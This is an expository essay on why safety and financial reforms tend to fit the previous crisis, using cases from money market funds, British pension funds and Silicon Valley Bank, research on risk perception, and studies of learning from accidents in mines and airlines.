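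The fund companies' actions fit this account. Goldman Sachs bought $1.4 billion of assets from one of its own funds and $391 million from another, and Bank of New York Mellon bought almost $2.2 billion from one of its funds. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says they did this to keep the funds above 30%, since the funds were in no danger of falling below a dollar a share. No fund imposed a gate. On 18 March the Federal Reserve announced that it would lend banks the money to buy assets from the funds, and the run faded.

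The danger was foreseeable in 2014, when Kara Stein, one of the SEC's five commissioners, voted against the rule partly because a gate might make investors run sooner. A gate helps a fund that is already in a run, but the reformers gave less thought to how investors would behave beforehand, when they could see that a gate might be imposed. Like the Eastland's lifeboats, the safety measure itself added to the danger.

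In 2023 the SEC removed the gates and the link between fees and the 30% line. It raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets to 50% and required institutional prime funds to charge a fee on days when investors withdraw more than 5% of the assets. The fee makes departing investors pay the cost of selling assets, which lowers the reward for leaving early. No one has yet seen whether investors will rush to withdraw before a day when the fee applies.

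### The British pension fund crisis of 2022

Many British employers owe their former staff a fixed pension for life. The sum a pension fund needs today to meet those promises rises when interest rates fall, so funds hold long-dated British government bonds, called gilts, which gain value at the same time. Most could not afford enough gilts while also holding shares for growth, so they borrowed to buy more gilts, a method called liability-driven investment. Smaller funds did this through shared pools.

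Suppose a pool has £100 million of its own and borrows £200 million, and puts the whole £300 million into gilts whose price falls about 20% for each percentage point that yields rise. Yields rise by one point:

- value of the gilts: £300 million × 0.8 = £240 million
- the pool's own money: £240 million − £200 million = £40 million
- borrowing compared with its own money: from 2 times to 5 times

To get back to 2 times, the pool has to sell £120 million of gilts or collect more cash from its pension funds. Those funds were in no danger of failing to pay pensions, because higher yields had cut what they owed by more than they lost. But their trustees might need a week or more to find the cash.

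On 23 September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how the government would pay for them. Thirty-year gilt yields rose by more than a percentage point in a few days. Pools began to sell gilts, which pushed yields higher and forced more sales. The Bank of England later told Parliament that it had faced the prospect of at least £50 billion of forced sales in a market that normally traded about £12 billion of long-dated gilts a day. On 28 September it offered to buy up to £5 billion a day. By 14 October it had bought £19.3 billion, less than a third of what it had been willing to buy, and by mid-January it had sold all of it.

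In 2018 the Bank had published warnings about the cash demands on pension funds that borrowed in this way. But the tests that the funds and their managers relied on assumed much smaller moves in yields than occurred, and most of the shared pools were based in Ireland and Luxembourg, where British regulators had no direct authority. In 2023 the Bank's financial policy committee recommended that the pools be able to survive a rise in yields of 2.5 percentage points, a figure based on the episode with some margin added. The reform is narrow but sensible, since the next crisis of this kind would probably again be a fast rise in gilt yields.

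British pension funds borrowed because interest rates were low and because of the way accountants measured pension promises. Bank rules did not push this risk out of the banks, which had never owed those pensions. The episode therefore supports the criticism that the reforms left a hazard uncovered, but not the stronger criticism that they moved the hazard elsewhere.

### How large nonbank finance has become

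Nonbanks held 51.0% of the world's financial assets at the end of 2024, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025). Their assets grew 9.4% that year to $256.8 trillion, while banks' assets grew 4.7%.

The board's figure counts every financial institution that is not a bank, a central bank or a public financial institution. It includes insurers and pension funds, which have their own regulators, so it does not show that half of finance is now unregulated, as people often assume. The board's narrower count, of activities that might produce runs or other bank-like dangers, is $76.3 trillion, or 15.4% of financial assets. Investment funds from which investors might suddenly withdraw make up three-quarters of that. The board adds that even this count may overstate the danger, because it ignores existing safeguards. Much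 of the growth also does not reflect business moving to nonbanks. Rising share prices account for over 85% of the increase in equity funds' assets in 2024, and nonbanks' share of all assets was about where it had been before the pandemic.

The board was more worried about private credit, in which funds lend directly to companies, because it could not measure this lending. The statistics that regulators collect have no standard definition of private credit, so countries had to identify the lenders from proxies and market intelligence. In July 2025 the board had also published nonbinding recommendations on borrowing by nonbanks, which asked governments to close the gaps in their data and to consider limits on borrowing or higher minimum collateral for loans. American Banker's *Global nonbank sector surged in 2024* reports that American regulators have said they want to bring nonbanks into the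 bank regulatory system.

### Did the rules push risk out of the banks?

The usual story is that higher capital made lending expensive for banks, so lending moved to companies that the rules did not cover. Acharya, Cetorelli and Tuckman (2024), in *Where Do Banks End and NBFIs Begin?*, accept that regulation is part of the cause but dispute the picture of risk leaving. They think that the risks of banks and nonbanks have become so interwoven that they have changed form instead. (NBFI stands for nonbank financial intermediary.)

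In a hypothetical case, a bank that lends $100 million to a company must hold $10 million of capital against the loan. If a private credit fund makes the loan instead, using $35 million from its investors and $65 million borrowed from the same bank, the investors take the first $35 million of any loss. Regulators therefore treat the bank's loan to the fund as much safer and require perhaps $1.5 million of capital. The bank appears to have stopped lending to the company, but it still bears any loss beyond $35 million, the part of the risk that matters in a catastrophe. It may also have promised the fund a credit line that the fund will draw on in the same week as every other fund.

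The economists tested this in several ways. In regulatory data, they found that banks were still exposed to credit and funding risks that had seemed to move to nonbanks, and to sudden demands from the credit lines they had granted. They also found that the abnormal returns of banks and nonbanks, meaning the share price movements that the general market does not explain, were correlated, as were market measures of how much each would suffer in a crisis. If regulation had separated the two sectors, their abnormal returns should have been largely unrelated.

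This is good evidence that the sectors share risks, but weaker evidence of why, since two sectors that had grown side by side for unrelated reasons and owned similar assets would also move together. A study could measure how much the rules contributed by comparing kinds of lending that the new rules made expensive for banks with kinds that they left alone. AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds and private credit funds, calls the worries about private credit "misplaced". Its members would bear the cost of new rules, but its view has some support from a neutral source. The Financial Stability Board leaves most private credit lenders out of its narrower count on the grounds that their investors generally cannot withdraw their money in a run.

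The dispute matters less for policy than it seems to. If risk moved from banks to nonbanks, regulators should extend their oversight to the nonbanks. If banks and nonbanks grew together, regulators should examine both together, including the loans between them, as Acharya and his colleagues recommend. In either case, a supervisor who looks only at a bank's own loans will miss some of the risks that could make it fail.

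### Silicon Valley Bank and the wrong interest rates

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups. Its deposits tripled between 2019 and 2021 as investors invested heavily in its customers, and it put much of the deposits into long-dated bonds when yields were very low. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation. The bonds lost value, and the start-ups began drawing down their accounts. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

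Supervisors had spent a decade testing large banks for a different danger. The Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022), published weeks before interest rates began to rise, had a severe scenario in which unemployment reaches 10%, share prices fall 55% and house prices fall 28.5%. The scenario is a harsher version of the 2008 crisis, and interest rates fall in it as they did then.

| Path | Three-month Treasury rate | Ten-year Treasury yield |
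|---|---|---|
| Severe scenario, 2022 to early 2025 | Near zero throughout | Falls to 0.75%, then rises to 1.5% |
| Baseline scenario, 2022 to early 2025 | Rises to about 1.5% | Rises from about 1.5% to about 2.5% |
| What happened | From 0.4% in March 2022 to nearly 5% in March 2023 | 3.88% at the end of 2022 |

The actual three-month rates come from Bloomberg (2023) and the ten-year yield from Mises Wire, a free-market site.

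Silicon Valley Bank had paid about $120 billion for its bonds. As a rule of thumb, the value of such bonds falls by roughly 6% for each percentage point that yields rise, and gains as much when they fall:

- severe scenario, yields down 0.75 points: $120 billion × 6 × 0.0075 = a gain of $5.4 billion
- actual change in 2022, yields up about 2.4 points: $120 billion × 6 × 0.024 = a loss of $17.3 billion

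The bank's actual unrealised losses at the end of 2022 were close to $18 billion, more than the $13.7 billion of common equity it reported to regulators. Yet the scenario meant to be the most severe would have made its bonds look like a source of strength.

The Federal Reserve tested banks against rising interest rates in 2013 and 2015, Bloomberg reports. In both scenarios, short-term yields rose to 2.5% within a year, and in the 2015 version they rose by nearly three more points over the next two years. All 31 banks passed the 2015 test. The Fed then returned to recession scenarios. Its 2022 test included rising Treasury yields in an extra market shock, but only for banks with large trading operations.

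The habit arose because central banks usually cut rates in a recession, and because bad loans had caused the losses that nearly destroyed the system in 2008. But inflation was already about 8% when the 2022 scenarios came out, and even the baseline, taken from ordinary economic forecasts, had rates rising. Steven Kelly, a researcher at the Yale Program on Financial Stability, told Bloomberg that the Federal Reserve missed an opportunity that year. He also thought a stress test might have been the wrong tool for finding this bank's problems.

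### Thirty days and two days

The withdrawals also differed from official assumptions. In the liquidity coverage ratio, regulators assumed that 3% to 40% of ordinary retail and business deposits would leave over 30 days, depending on the type. The Basel Committee's *The 2023 banking turmoil and liquidity risk* (2024) compares those rates with actual runs.

| Bank | Share of deposits withdrawn | Days |
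|---|---|---|
| IndyMac (2008) | 8% | 14 |
| Washington Mutual (2008) | 10% | 10 |
| Northern Rock (2007) | 20% | 4 |
| Credit Suisse (2023) | 25% | 7 |
| First Republic (2023) | 57% | 90 |
| Silicon Valley Bank (2023) | 85% | 2 |

The last figure includes $100 billion that the bank expected customers to withdraw on 10 March, but they never received it because regulators closed the bank that morning. Banking Dive puts the same $142 billion at 81% of deposits at the end of 2022. First Republic's run was also faster than it looks, since the bank lost about 37% of its deposits in two business days. The committee warns that the figures are not strictly comparable, partly because the rule's rates differ by type of deposit and each bank had a different mix.

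With those cautions, the American runs of 2008 fell within the official assumptions, but those of 2023 did not. In May 2026 the FDIC (2026), the agency that insures American bank deposits, published a study of individual transactions at three failed banks. Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank* reports its finding that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank lost half their deposits in three business days, and that the largest uninsured depositors led the withdrawals. Because insurance stops at $250,000, a start-up with $10 million in its account had a strong reason to leave first. Its investors were also talking to one another, and it could move the money by phone.

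When the committee designed the ratio, faster electronic payments and the danger of relying on large uninsured deposits were both foreseeable. But a loss of four-fifths of deposits in two days had no precedent among the well-known cases, and a rule written for such a run would require a bank to keep most of its deposits in cash, leaving it little to lend. The Basel Committee has suggested thinking of the ratio as a way to "buy time" for the authorities to act. On that view, the 30-day period was never a forecast, but supervisors need to know that they may have only an afternoon to act.

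### The loosening of 2018 and 2019

A rival explanation is that the reforms were sound and politicians weakened them. In 2018, after lobbying by Silicon Valley Bank and others, Congress raised the asset threshold at which the stricter rules automatically applied to a bank from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply them to banks with more than $100 billion, but its 2019 rule applied only a light version to most banks of that size.

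In its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Federal Reserve worked out what the old rules would have required. The bank would have been subject to the full liquidity coverage ratio and would have fallen short of it, with about 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023. It would have had to count losses on some of its bonds against its capital. Its first official stress test would have been in 2020 instead of 2024, and it would also have had to run its own stress tests.

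Each of these would have helped less than it first appears. In February the bank was about $14 billion short of the full ratio, which implies that the rule required roughly $80 billion to cover deposit withdrawals and other outflows. Its customers wanted to withdraw $142 billion. Even if the bank had held exactly the required amount and sold all of it at full value by the morning of 10 March, it could have paid only 56% of what they wanted. Finadium cites a lower estimate from the Yale program, which put the bank's ratio at 75% at the end of 2022, but that shortfall was only $18 billion. Kelly told Fortune (2023) that "you're never going to write liquidity regulations that are strict enough" to stop a run on a fundamentally unviable bank.

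Similarly, the old capital rule would have cut the bank's common equity ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the 7% standard, because it counted losses only on bonds that the bank had labelled as available for sale. The bank had labelled most of its bonds as ones it would hold to maturity, and about $15 billion of its losses were on those bonds. The official stress test it would have taken in 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall.

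Unlike the American banks that failed, Credit Suisse was subject to the liquidity coverage ratio, and it met the standard. It still lost a quarter of its deposits in a week in March 2023, and the Swiss government arranged its sale to UBS. Many of its liquid assets turned out to be tied up in daily operations, and it was reluctant to use the rest because it thought it would have to announce that it had fallen below the requirement.

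The strongest argument for blaming the loosening is that the old rules would have pushed Silicon Valley Bank to act sooner. It would have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter and consider the risks particular to its business, most obviously interest rates, in its own stress tests. With the published ratio falling towards 83%, investors and supervisors would have raised concerns in mid-2022, while the bank still had months to act. The Federal Reserve concludes that the changes produced a weaker framework for a firm like this one, and that the old requirements "may have" made it more resilient. It also acknowledges that its staff wrote the review in under seven weeks and with hindsight.

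The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, criticises the review for blaming the 2018 law rather than inflation and the Federal Reserve's rate rises. The Congressional Research Service (2023), which advises Congress, noted the argument that ordinary supervision, which applies to every bank, was more likely than the stricter rules to catch a problem with interest rates. The bank's record supports that argument. It had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and in April 2022 its managers responded by changing the assumptions in their model. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank from rising rates. In his covering letter to the review (Federal Reserve, 2023), Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official in charge of supervision, called the bank's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and wrote that his own supervisors had not acted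 forcefully enough.

The loosening probably made the failure more likely, chiefly by removing disclosures and tests that would have forced a debate earlier. It does not explain why the official severe scenario assumed changes in the wrong direction, since Congress did not set that scenario. Barr wants several stress scenarios instead of one, as Hallett recommended for British pandemic planning. The Federal Reserve had already added a second market shock, closer to the conditions of the time, to its 2023 tests, but banks faced no penalty for doing badly in it.

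To stop the run from spreading, the government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, insured or not. The FDIC estimates the resulting loss at $16.7 billion, which uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne (Congressional Research Service, *Bank Failures*, 2026). A new law requires a failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on how it supervised the bank.

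## Why reforms fit the last event, and when they do not

Critics accused British pandemic planners, American aviation officials, lifeboat reformers and bank regulators of preparing too narrowly for the previous crisis. The four cases differ on foreseeability, repeats, harm and rival explanations.

| Reform and later event | Foreseeable in writing? | Stopped a repeat? | Made the later event worse? | Other explanations |
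|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2011 influenza plan; Covid-19 | Partly in 2011, clearly by 2016 | Unknown, as no severe influenza pandemic has come, but a 2016 exercise suggests not | Mostly failed to help, though it reassured ministers | A doctrine of coping with deaths; unfinished work |
| Cockpit doors after 9/11; Germanwings crash | Danger from staff, yes; a pilot locking out his captain, no | No repeat since 2001, but passengers and intelligence agencies changed too | Yes, the lock kept the captain out | The co-pilot's hidden illness; unclear confidentiality rules |
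| Lifeboat rules after the Titanic; Eastland capsizing | Yes, a shipowner warned the Senate in 1913 | The Eastland was no test; boats help when a ship sinks slowly | Probably, by a small amount | An unstable design; mishandled ballast |
| Bank rules after 2008; crises of 2020, 2022 and 2023 | Mostly, but not a two-day run | Probably, as banks withstood 2020 with government help | Money market gates probably did; most other rules only failed to help | The loosening of 2018 and 2019; bad management at Silicon Valley Bank |

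The cockpit lock, the lifeboats and the money market gates all added to the later harm because they were present on ordinary days. Lifeboats add weight to a ship on every voyage, a cockpit lock works on every flight, and investors can read the rule about gates long before a run. Reformers had thought hard about what each measure would do if the original disaster happened again, and much less about what it would do the rest of the time.

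Public pressure also varied across the cases. The lifeboat and airport checkpoint reforms followed disasters that millions of people read about or watched. Civil servants chose Britain's SARS scenario, and Federal Reserve staff wrote the recession scenario, with almost no public attention. A single cause is therefore unlikely to explain all four.

### Dangers that come easily to mind

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment they asked whether certain letters, such as K, appear more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most people chose the first. All the letters tested are more common in third place, but words that begin with K are easier to think of. The shortcut usually works, since common things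 are easier to remember. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes an event memorable, such as film of a burning skyscraper.

A frightening danger can also make people ignore the odds. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports that people who read a vivid description of the cancer risk from arsenic in water would pay no more to remove a risk than to remove one a tenth as large. In a second experiment, people asked for the same payment for a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as for a certain one. If voters respond to disasters this way, a politician gets about as much credit for reducing a tiny risk as for reducing a large one, provided both are equally frightening.

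After 9/11, the United States spent far more on protecting aircraft than on protecting trains and buses, which looks like preparing too narrowly for the last disaster. According to Brian Jenkins's *Aviation Security* (RAND, 2012), terrorists attacked airliners and airports 75 times between 9/11 and the end of 2011, killing 157 people, and attacked trains and buses nearly 2,000 times, killing about 4,000. Jenkins still thinks aircraft deserve special attention, because the destruction of one American airliner could push the country into another war. The low number of aviation deaths is also partly a result of the spending.

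Availability explains why people overreact to a recent disaster, but people also underrate rare dangers, especially when they learn from their own experience. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* offers one explanation, which is that people look back for the moments most like the present one and choose whatever worked best then. There may be very few such moments. In an experiment with repeated gambles, a player in the 64th round who had just suffered a rare loss could look back on fewer than five similar moments, while a player who had not lost in the last three rounds could look back on about 44. If a loss comes up once in 20 rounds, five past rounds will contain no loss 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so a player who relies on them will usually conclude that the gamble is safe.

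The pattern fits the British officials who remembered the mild swine flu of 2009 and the FAA staff who had seen no domestic hijacking for a decade, though gambles for small stakes are very different from pandemic planning. At a conference in 1989, Jenkins had described suicidal hijackers crashing an airliner into a city, as an extrapolation rather than a prediction, but nobody in the FAA could remember such a case. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that people who pay little attention to probability can make both errors. They worry too much about some dangers, and may treat others as nonexistent even when the lifetime chance of harm is far from trivial.

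### Alarm that feeds on itself

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how individual misjudgments can reinforce one another. A few people voice alarm about a danger and reporters repeat it. Others find the danger more believable because they hear about it so often, and they repeat it too. Some who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Legislators then respond to a public that looks more united than it is. Campaigners can start the process deliberately, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that the results are sometimes good, since a real danger may need a campaign before anyone acts.

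One of their examples is TWA Flight 800, which exploded off Long Island in July 1996 and killed all 230 people aboard. Many Americans suspected a bomb or a missile. In 1997, a commission appointed by President Bill Clinton recommended more explosive-detection machines for airports. Years later, investigators concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had probably caused the explosion, so officials had been preparing for a repeat of an attack that probably never happened. The suspicion of an attack probably also strengthened the FAA's belief that bombs were the main danger.

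Sunstein and Kuran want to protect civil servants from mass demands for new rules and to give the public an accessible scientific database on risks. Protecting officials from these demands would probably have helped after TWA 800, but it would have done nothing for British pandemic planning, where officials already worked far from public view and made their errors without panic. Such protection also cuts officials off from outsiders who notice that a scenario is missing.

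### Learning from one event

Even a calm and careful official has little evidence to work with after a rare disaster. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, examined how organisations interpret history from infrequent events. They point out that an organisation has to balance its need for members to agree on an interpretation with its need for that interpretation to be right. The methods they observed did not guarantee agreement, accuracy, better performance or survival.

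Officials often find it easier to agree on a plan based on the last event than on one for an event of unknown size. British officials could all accept SARS as a model because its figures were on record. Their expert committee advised that it could not yet estimate the size of the next outbreak, which gave them no number to put in a table.

Mathematicians have studied a version of this problem. They call the chance that the next event will be of a kind absent from the record the "missing mass". A standard way to estimate it, the Good–Turing method, is to take the share of past events that are the only one of their kind:

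- estimated chance of a new kind = kinds seen exactly once ÷ events on record

If a record has 20 disasters, of which four are the only ones of their kind, the estimated chance that the next disaster will be of a new kind is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. If the record has only one disaster, the estimate is 1 ÷ 1, or 100%, which is no use to a planner. More data help but don't remove the difficulty. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can reliably estimate this chance to within a given proportion of its true value unless it also assumes something about how the probabilities are distributed.

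Planners need more than a list of past disasters to decide how much to spend on preparing for new kinds. In pandemic planning, the effort it had taken to stop SARS was a reason to consider a related virus that was harder to contain, even though no such virus was on record.

Organisations also give extra weight to nearby evidence. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* summarises Daniel Levinthal and James March's argument that organisations learn shortsightedly because people notice feedback more when it is close in time and place. This may be why British planners gave more weight to their country's limited experience of SARS than to South Korea's much larger MERS outbreak.

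### The policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a different explanation in a 1984 book based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He thought that three things develop largely separately: the problems that the public and officials recognize, the solutions that specialists draft and refine, and the political mood. Large reforms become possible when the three come together, often after a disaster. Kingdon called this a policy window and stressed that it soon closes. That rarely leaves time to design anything new, which favors people who already have a proposal and have been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

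If ready-made solutions win, as Kingdon's theory holds, a reform may fit an older disaster better than the one that prompted it, a possibility that critics of narrow reform tend to miss. The screening of all checked bags after 9/11 is a clear case, since it addressed the threat behind the Lockerbie bombing. La Follette put his lifeboat rule into a bill about sailors' rights as well as safety. Such reforms can widen protection without being politically harder to pass, or they can use up the opportunity for reform on an unrelated project.

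The response to Chernobyl shows how much depends on preparation. The reactor exploded in April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. Within five months governments had agreed two treaties, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them afterward. They moved quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, employed nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties, and had the Soviet Union as a member. Neither treaty is limited to accidents like Chernobyl. The duty to warn other countries, for example, applies to a reactor accident of any cause if the radiation might cross a border.

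Two other accidents suggest that a shocking event is not enough to produce a treaty. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, in which almost none of the radiation escaped, changed American regulation but led to no treaty. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, which had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Treaties on warning and assistance already existed, so there was also less left to agree on.

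Kingdon's theory is easier to apply after a reform has passed or failed than before. An observer can always say that a policy window was open if the reform passed, or that the politics were wrong if it failed. The theory is more useful as a guide to preparation, because it suggests drafting the broad version of a reform before a disaster. If only a narrow draft exists, legislators in a hurry will probably pass that one.

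### Inquiries into one event

After most large disasters, a government appoints an inquiry. Its investigators can demand documents and testimony that nobody else can get, but their instructions usually confine them to one event. So they can show in detail why a ship lacked lifeboats, but it is much harder for them to show that a different ship is unstable.

This focus often fails even to prevent repeats. Cooke (2003) suspects that every disaster inquiry has recommended ways to prevent a similar disaster, and asks why similar ones keep happening. He blames the lack of a working system for learning from the smaller incidents that come first. Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) looked back on more than a decade of methods for analysing accidents and concluded that they had only partly delivered what people hoped for. They cite the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, whose causes resembled those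 of the Challenger disaster 17 years earlier.

Blame narrows an inquiry further, because once investigators have found a culprit, removing that person looks like a solution. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023), which includes a history of how governments came to regulate dangerous technologies, describes this "blame game" as a major obstacle to prevention because it draws attention away from how technical, human and organisational faults combine. In the Eastland litigation, for example, a finding against the chief engineer left the ship's design and the lack of a stability test by inspectors out of the explanation.

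Investigators can choose to look beyond the event they are studying, as Hallett, the French investigators of the Germanwings crash and the Eastland inquiry board did in their recommendations. All three asked what weakness the disaster had exposed and where else it might matter, although preventing an exact repeat would have been easier.

### Measures that stay

Path dependence means that an early choice persists because it is hard to change later. The economist Paul David popularized the idea in 1985 with an article about the QWERTY keyboard. He argued that typists learned the layout because offices had bought it, and offices kept buying it because typists knew it, so it survived whether or not a better one existed. Other economists have disputed whether the rival keyboards were better, but the mechanism is less controversial. Rules are at least as prone to it as keyboards, because companies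 buy equipment to comply with them, staff train to apply them, and courts and contracts come to refer to them.

Airport security developed in this way. Each plot led to a new procedure, while passenger numbers rose and screeners had more to do for each person. Jenkins observed that reviews after a catastrophe usually add measures and seldom reconsider the strategy. Officials also take a personal risk when they remove a rule, because they will be blamed if an attack follows but are unlikely to be blamed for the long queues that result from keeping it.

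He proposed that several research institutions outside government each design an aviation security system from scratch, and that reviewers combine the best ideas. If the result looked like the existing system, he wrote, the public could at least take some comfort from that. This would be a useful check, but the designers would remember the same recent plots as everyone else, so those plots could still influence their designs.

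Jenkins's own figures are also a reason to be cautious about dropping old measures. Between 9/11 and his essay, terrorists got a bomb aboard in all eight of their attempts, none of them at an American airport, but only two of the bombs worked. He thinks screening had forced bomb-makers to use small devices without metal parts, which are easier to hide but less reliable. If he is right, the accumulated narrow measures protected passengers even though they didn't keep these bombs off the planes.

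### Splitting a budget between two hazards

So far the causes make narrow reform look like a mistake, but concentrating on one danger can be the right choice. A small calculation shows when. Suppose that a government faces two hazards. Without protection, the first costs 3 units a year on average and the second costs 2. The government has 10 units to spend, and spending x on a hazard multiplies its loss by exp(−x/5). Each unit of spending therefore removes about 18% of whatever loss remains, so the first units do the most good. If the government spends x on the first hazard and the rest on the second:

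- total yearly loss = 3 × exp(−x/5) + 2 × exp(−(10 − x)/5)

| Spent on first hazard | Spent on second hazard | Loss from first | Loss from second | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.41 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.61 | 1.34 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 1.84 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.00 | 0.27 | 3.27 |

The best split is about 6 units for the first hazard and 4 for the second. At that point the two remaining losses are equal, and moving a unit either way does not reduce the total loss. Spending everything on the first hazard leaves a loss of 2.41, a third more than the best split does. An even split is only 2% worse than the best one, so a planner who doesn't know which hazard is larger can do well by treating them alike.

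Spending the whole budget on the first hazard is best only if its loss is more than 1 ÷ 0.135, or 7.4, times the second's. After 10 units of spending, exp(−2), or 13.5%, of the first hazard's loss remains, and the next unit should go to that hazard only if this remainder is larger than the second hazard's entire loss.

The threshold depends on the budget. With only 2 units to spend, it falls to exp(0.4), or 1.49, and since the first hazard is 1.5 times the second, the government should spend everything on the first. A poor country, or a small office like Britain's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, may therefore be right to plan for only one danger even where a richer one should plan for more. By this reasoning, Katharine Hammond's defence that her staff lacked the capacity for more scenarios is sound if the budget was fixed. It is harder to say whether a government that could lose hundreds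 of thousands of people should have set the budget so low.

In the model, mild overreaction to the last disaster adds little to the loss, and large losses come from spending nothing on the second hazard. If the first hazard has just struck and the public believes it costs 6 a year, twice the true figure, the government spends 7.7 units on it and 2.3 on the other. The true loss is then 1.91, only 6% above the lowest possible. If the public believes the first hazard costs 15 a year, five times the true figure, the government spends everything on it, and the loss is a third above the lowest possible.

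General measures change the calculation again. Suppose a laboratory network works against both hazards but is only half as effective against each as a specialised defence. Spending all 10 units on it gives a loss of 5 × exp(−1), or 1.84, the same as an even split. If it is slightly more than half as effective, it beats every possible split. With more than two hazards, a general measure can be even less effective against each one and still match an even split. This is why measures such as a ship's radio watch can be worth more than they seem to be in any one emergency.

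The model leaves out a good deal:

- Displacement, which can raise the expected loss from the second hazard when the first is protected.
- Harm from the defence itself, as with the Eastland's lifeboats.
- Start-up costs. Two units may buy nothing at all if the smallest useful laboratory costs four.
- Unlisted hazards. The government has to know that the second one exists and roughly how large it is.
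- The size of the worst case. A yearly average treats a small loss every year like a huge one every century, though a country may never recover from the second.
- New information. A disaster can be real evidence that its cause is more common than anyone thought, in which case spending more on it is not an error.

### Evidence from mines and airlines

Some industries have enough accidents for researchers to measure whether organisations learn from them. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen (2009) studied fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. His data covered 938 fatal accidents and 20,864 mines, according to Brigham Young University, where he taught. After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine was about 85% lower for two years. The effect then faded, and by about the fifth year the mine was as dangerous as before. At other American mines,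 the chance fell by only 2.5% to 3%. A minor accident cut the chance of a fatal one at the same mine by 7%, and only for a year.

Madsen's data could not show why mines learned or forgot. He suspected that a death reminded people to follow safety procedures they already had, and that the memory was lost as workers left. Annual turnover in the industry was 37%. If every worker were equally likely to leave, 40% of those present at an accident would still be there after two years and 10% after five, which roughly matches how fast the lessons faded. New workers probably leave more often than longer-serving ones, so the real shares are likely to be higher.

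If he is right, mines improve after a death because people pay more attention. Attention helps prevent many kinds of accident, but it wears off. An armoured cockpit door protects against fewer threats and keeps working even when people no longer remember the attack.

A later study, *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015), casts doubt on the 85%. It used records from 2000 to 2014 and found that after a death at a mine, less severe accidents there fell by 14%, but the rate of severe ones did not change significantly, even though inspectors visited more often. The two studies cover different years, and the later one covers only underground mines, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but the size of the effect at the mine itself is uncertain.

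Larger disasters had a stronger effect. In the second year after an accident that killed five or more miners, less severe accidents at other mines in the same state were 18% below average and deaths were 80% below. Inspections at these mines did not increase, but the number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41%, and output per hour fell by 11%. Valuing a life at $6.5 million, Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated that the extra safety was worth $1.93 per hour worked and the lost output $4.84, or 2.51 times as much. On the same figures, the benefits would equal the costs only if a life were worth about $17.7 million. Some of the learning after a disaster may therefore be overreaction, even when it saves lives.

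Neither coal study distinguishes between accidents that resembled the last one and accidents that did not. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, came closer to that question with 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. Using federal investigators' reports, they sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years:

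- variety = −Σ p × ln(p), where p is the share of causes in each category

The score is higher when causes are spread more evenly across types. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical cause, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. An airline whose accidents all have the same single cause scores zero.

Airlines whose earlier accidents had more varied causes had fewer accidents and incidents later. The average rate was 4.07 per 100,000 departures. An airline whose causes were one standard deviation more varied, a typical difference between airlines, could expect about 0.88 fewer per 100,000 departures if the variety was within single accidents, or 1.66 fewer if it was across all its accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan controlled for the airline's size, age and profits, and for the number and severity of its earlier accidents.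 Repeated errors of one type did not reduce later errors of that type, except among accidents with a single cause.

An airline executive described how having different kinds of accidents can help a company find their common cause. In one year his company had two accidents that seemed unrelated. A pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on the engine drives, so both engines lost oil in flight. The airline had to look at both accidents together to see that its staff were rushing because managers cared so much about leaving on time. If both accidents had involved ice, the company might have written a rule about ice without addressing the rushing.

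The benefit of variety did not extend to the largest carriers, which already had lower accident rates and seemed to learn more from industry-wide experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that complex companies are already overloaded with varied information. A government is more like a large carrier than a small one, so it may gain less from variety than the overall result implies. Accidents were also not randomly assigned to airlines, and well-run airlines might differ from others in unmeasured ways.

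Training tends to dwell on familiar accidents. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, the writer complains that too many cockpit teamwork courses simply go over the runway collision at Tenerife or the crash near Cali, Colombia, which he thinks the industry has studied "to excess". He would prefer that they cover current accidents whose causes are harder to find.

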